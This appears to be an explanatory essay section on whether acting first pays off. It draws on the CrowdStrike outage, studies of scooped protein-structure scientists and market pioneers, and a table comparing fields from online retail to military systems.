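A fast mistake can do a lot of damage. CrowdStrike sends its customers frequent updates so that their computers can recognise new attacks quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand, which took days. Sending the update to a small group first would have delayed protection slightly and prevented most of the damage.

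Fast reactions clearly help in computer security, but the available figures measure how quickly each side acts, not how many attacks a given gain in speed would stop.

### Scientists who are scooped

Scientists often fear being scooped, which means that a rival publishes the same discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose when this happens. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists have to upload a structure before they publish it, and the data bank usually keeps it hidden for two to six months.

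Hill and Stein looked for cases where two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any rival's version became public, so each team had finished its work without seeing the others' data. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The winner was hard to predict from the teams' experience or reputation, so comparing winners with losers is fairly close to an experiment.

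Scooped papers were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all, though they were almost 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They received 21 percent fewer citations. For every 100 citations of the winning paper, the losing paper thus gets 79, which gives it a share of:

79 / (100 + 79) = 44 percent

If the first team kept the whole gain, the losers' share would be zero. Most of the difference in citations comes from which journals published the papers. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the losers had only 4 percent fewer citations.

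Reputation could outweigh being first. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much worse than it is. In a survey, 822 structural biologists guessed, on average, that a scooped paper would get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. They put the risk of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, but it was about 3 percent in the data. Such exaggerated fears can lead to rushed results, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first led to lower-quality work.

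Losing can still harm a career. Scooped scientists received 20 percent fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer. But a team can change its goal if it learns early enough that it has been scooped. Teams scooped after their experiments but before uploading took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams scooped later. They used the time to add more structures and to study what the protein does.

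These races are between projects that take months or years, so they reward working and thinking faster much more than reacting faster. The question of a protein's structure has one right answer, so the first paper can replace the second more easily than it could in a field with more open questions. The penalty for coming second might be larger in pure mathematics, since a second proof of a theorem adds less than a second experiment. Some journals have reduced the value of being first by agreeing to consider scooped papers for a limited time.

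### Market pioneers

Companies that are first to sell a new kind of product are reputed to dominate the market afterwards, but the early evidence for this was flawed. Studies before 1993 found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets. Most of this research covered only companies that had survived, and some of it let companies classify themselves as pioneers, so successful latecomers could count as pioneers once people had forgotten the company that really came first.

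In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) consulted newspapers, magazines and books published when each product was new. In the 36 product categories where they could identify the first seller, 47 percent of the pioneers had failed. Pioneers held an average of 10 percent of the market, counting the failures as zero, and led it in only 11 percent of categories.

For example, Chux sold disposable nappies from 1950, 11 years before Pampers. Trommer's Red Letter was the first light beer, 14 years before Miller Lite. Xerox entered the office copier market in 1959, nine years after 3M, and competed against some 30 manufacturers, though many people regard it as the market's inventor.

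A latecomer can copy the product at lower cost, use better technology and see what customers dislike about the first version. Golder and Tellis found that the companies leading each market in its early growth phase had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8 percent of these early leaders later failed, and they held an average of 28 percent of the market. But a typical latecomer should expect worse results, because Golder and Tellis chose these companies for their early success and many other latecomers must have done badly.

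Pioneers are better compared with an average brand. The study covers about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category, so an average brand would have about 10 percent of the market and a one-in-ten chance of leading it. The pioneers' figures were almost the same, at 10 and 11 percent. On this rough calculation, being first was neither a clear advantage nor a handicap.

The figures cover markets up to 1990, and most of the products were household goods. A pioneer may do better where each new customer makes the product more useful to the others, as with a telephone network. Bell, the first company to sell telephones, was one of the four pioneers that still led their markets. Even in the telephone market, a lead of months or years mattered, and nobody needed to react within seconds.

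### The fields compared

| Field | Conditions met | Advantage found |
|---|---|---|
| Online retail | prepared judgement and usually no limiting rule; the rest in part | 22% more profit for the fastest shop, in a model |
| Simulated dogfights | nearly all, though aircraft take time to turn | 5–0 against one pilot, with perfect information and superior aim |
| Last-second missile defence | all five, once the crew allows automatic fire | a person would usually be too late; no measured comparison |
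| Air strikes on fixed targets | few, and none if the information is out of date | over 1,000 targets of all kinds in a day; military benefit unknown |
| Computer security | quick expiry and fast surroundings; prepared judgement in part | breaches contained about 80 days sooner with AI and automation, partly for other reasons |
| Scientific discovery | the first team keeps some of the gain | 56% of the pair's citations for the winner |
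| New consumer products | no limiting rule | about none: pioneers lead 11% of markets |
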